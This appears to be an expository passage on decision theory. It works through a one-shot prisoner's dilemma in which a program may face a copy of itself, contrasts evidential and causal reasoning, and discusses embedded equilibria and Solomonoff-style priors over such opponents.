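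Suppose program A plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with Howard's payoffs. It assigns probability 0.8 to the opponent running the same program and making the same move, and 0.2 to the opponent tossing a fair coin. A's own move gives it no evidence about which opponent it faces. If A cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If A defects, the opponent cooperates with probability only 0.1, so A's expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs it would do so whenever it assigned a probability above one half to the opponent being a copy.

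This is close to Rapoport's argument for cooperation, but A needs only a prior, whereas Howard's MIRROR had to read its opponent's code. A causal decision theorist will object that A's move does not affect the opponent's, so defecting would have earned A one unit more whichever move the opponent made. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a player who is part of the world should treat its own choices as evidence about similar players. The two sides disagree about what counts as a rational choice, and better computation would not settle that.

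They prove that if the players' priors contain a grain of truth, play converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is nearly a best response to that player's beliefs, including beliefs about how its moves are related to those of others. These beliefs can be wrong about moves the player hardly ever makes. For example, if A comes to cooperate every time, it gets no further evidence about what happens when it defects.

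Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to obtain priors with a grain of truth, together with a prior like Solomonoff's that favours simple universes. They build on work in which a player predicts its own future moves instead of planning them. Wyeth and colleagues had already used the oracle to supply a suitable class of strategies for such players. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under a prior like Solomonoff's, a player's strategy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the second copy needs only an instruction to repeat the first.

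It is less clear how much cooperation this supports. If the instruction to copy takes ten binary digits, it divides the prior probability of a universe in which A faces its copy by about 1,000. Specifying any one unrelated opponent with a program of 1,000 digits reduces the prior probability far more, but there are so many possible opponents that together they can still be more probable than the copy. A might then start with a probability of only about 1/1,000 that it faces a copy, and it would need evidence to raise that to the one half required for cooperation.
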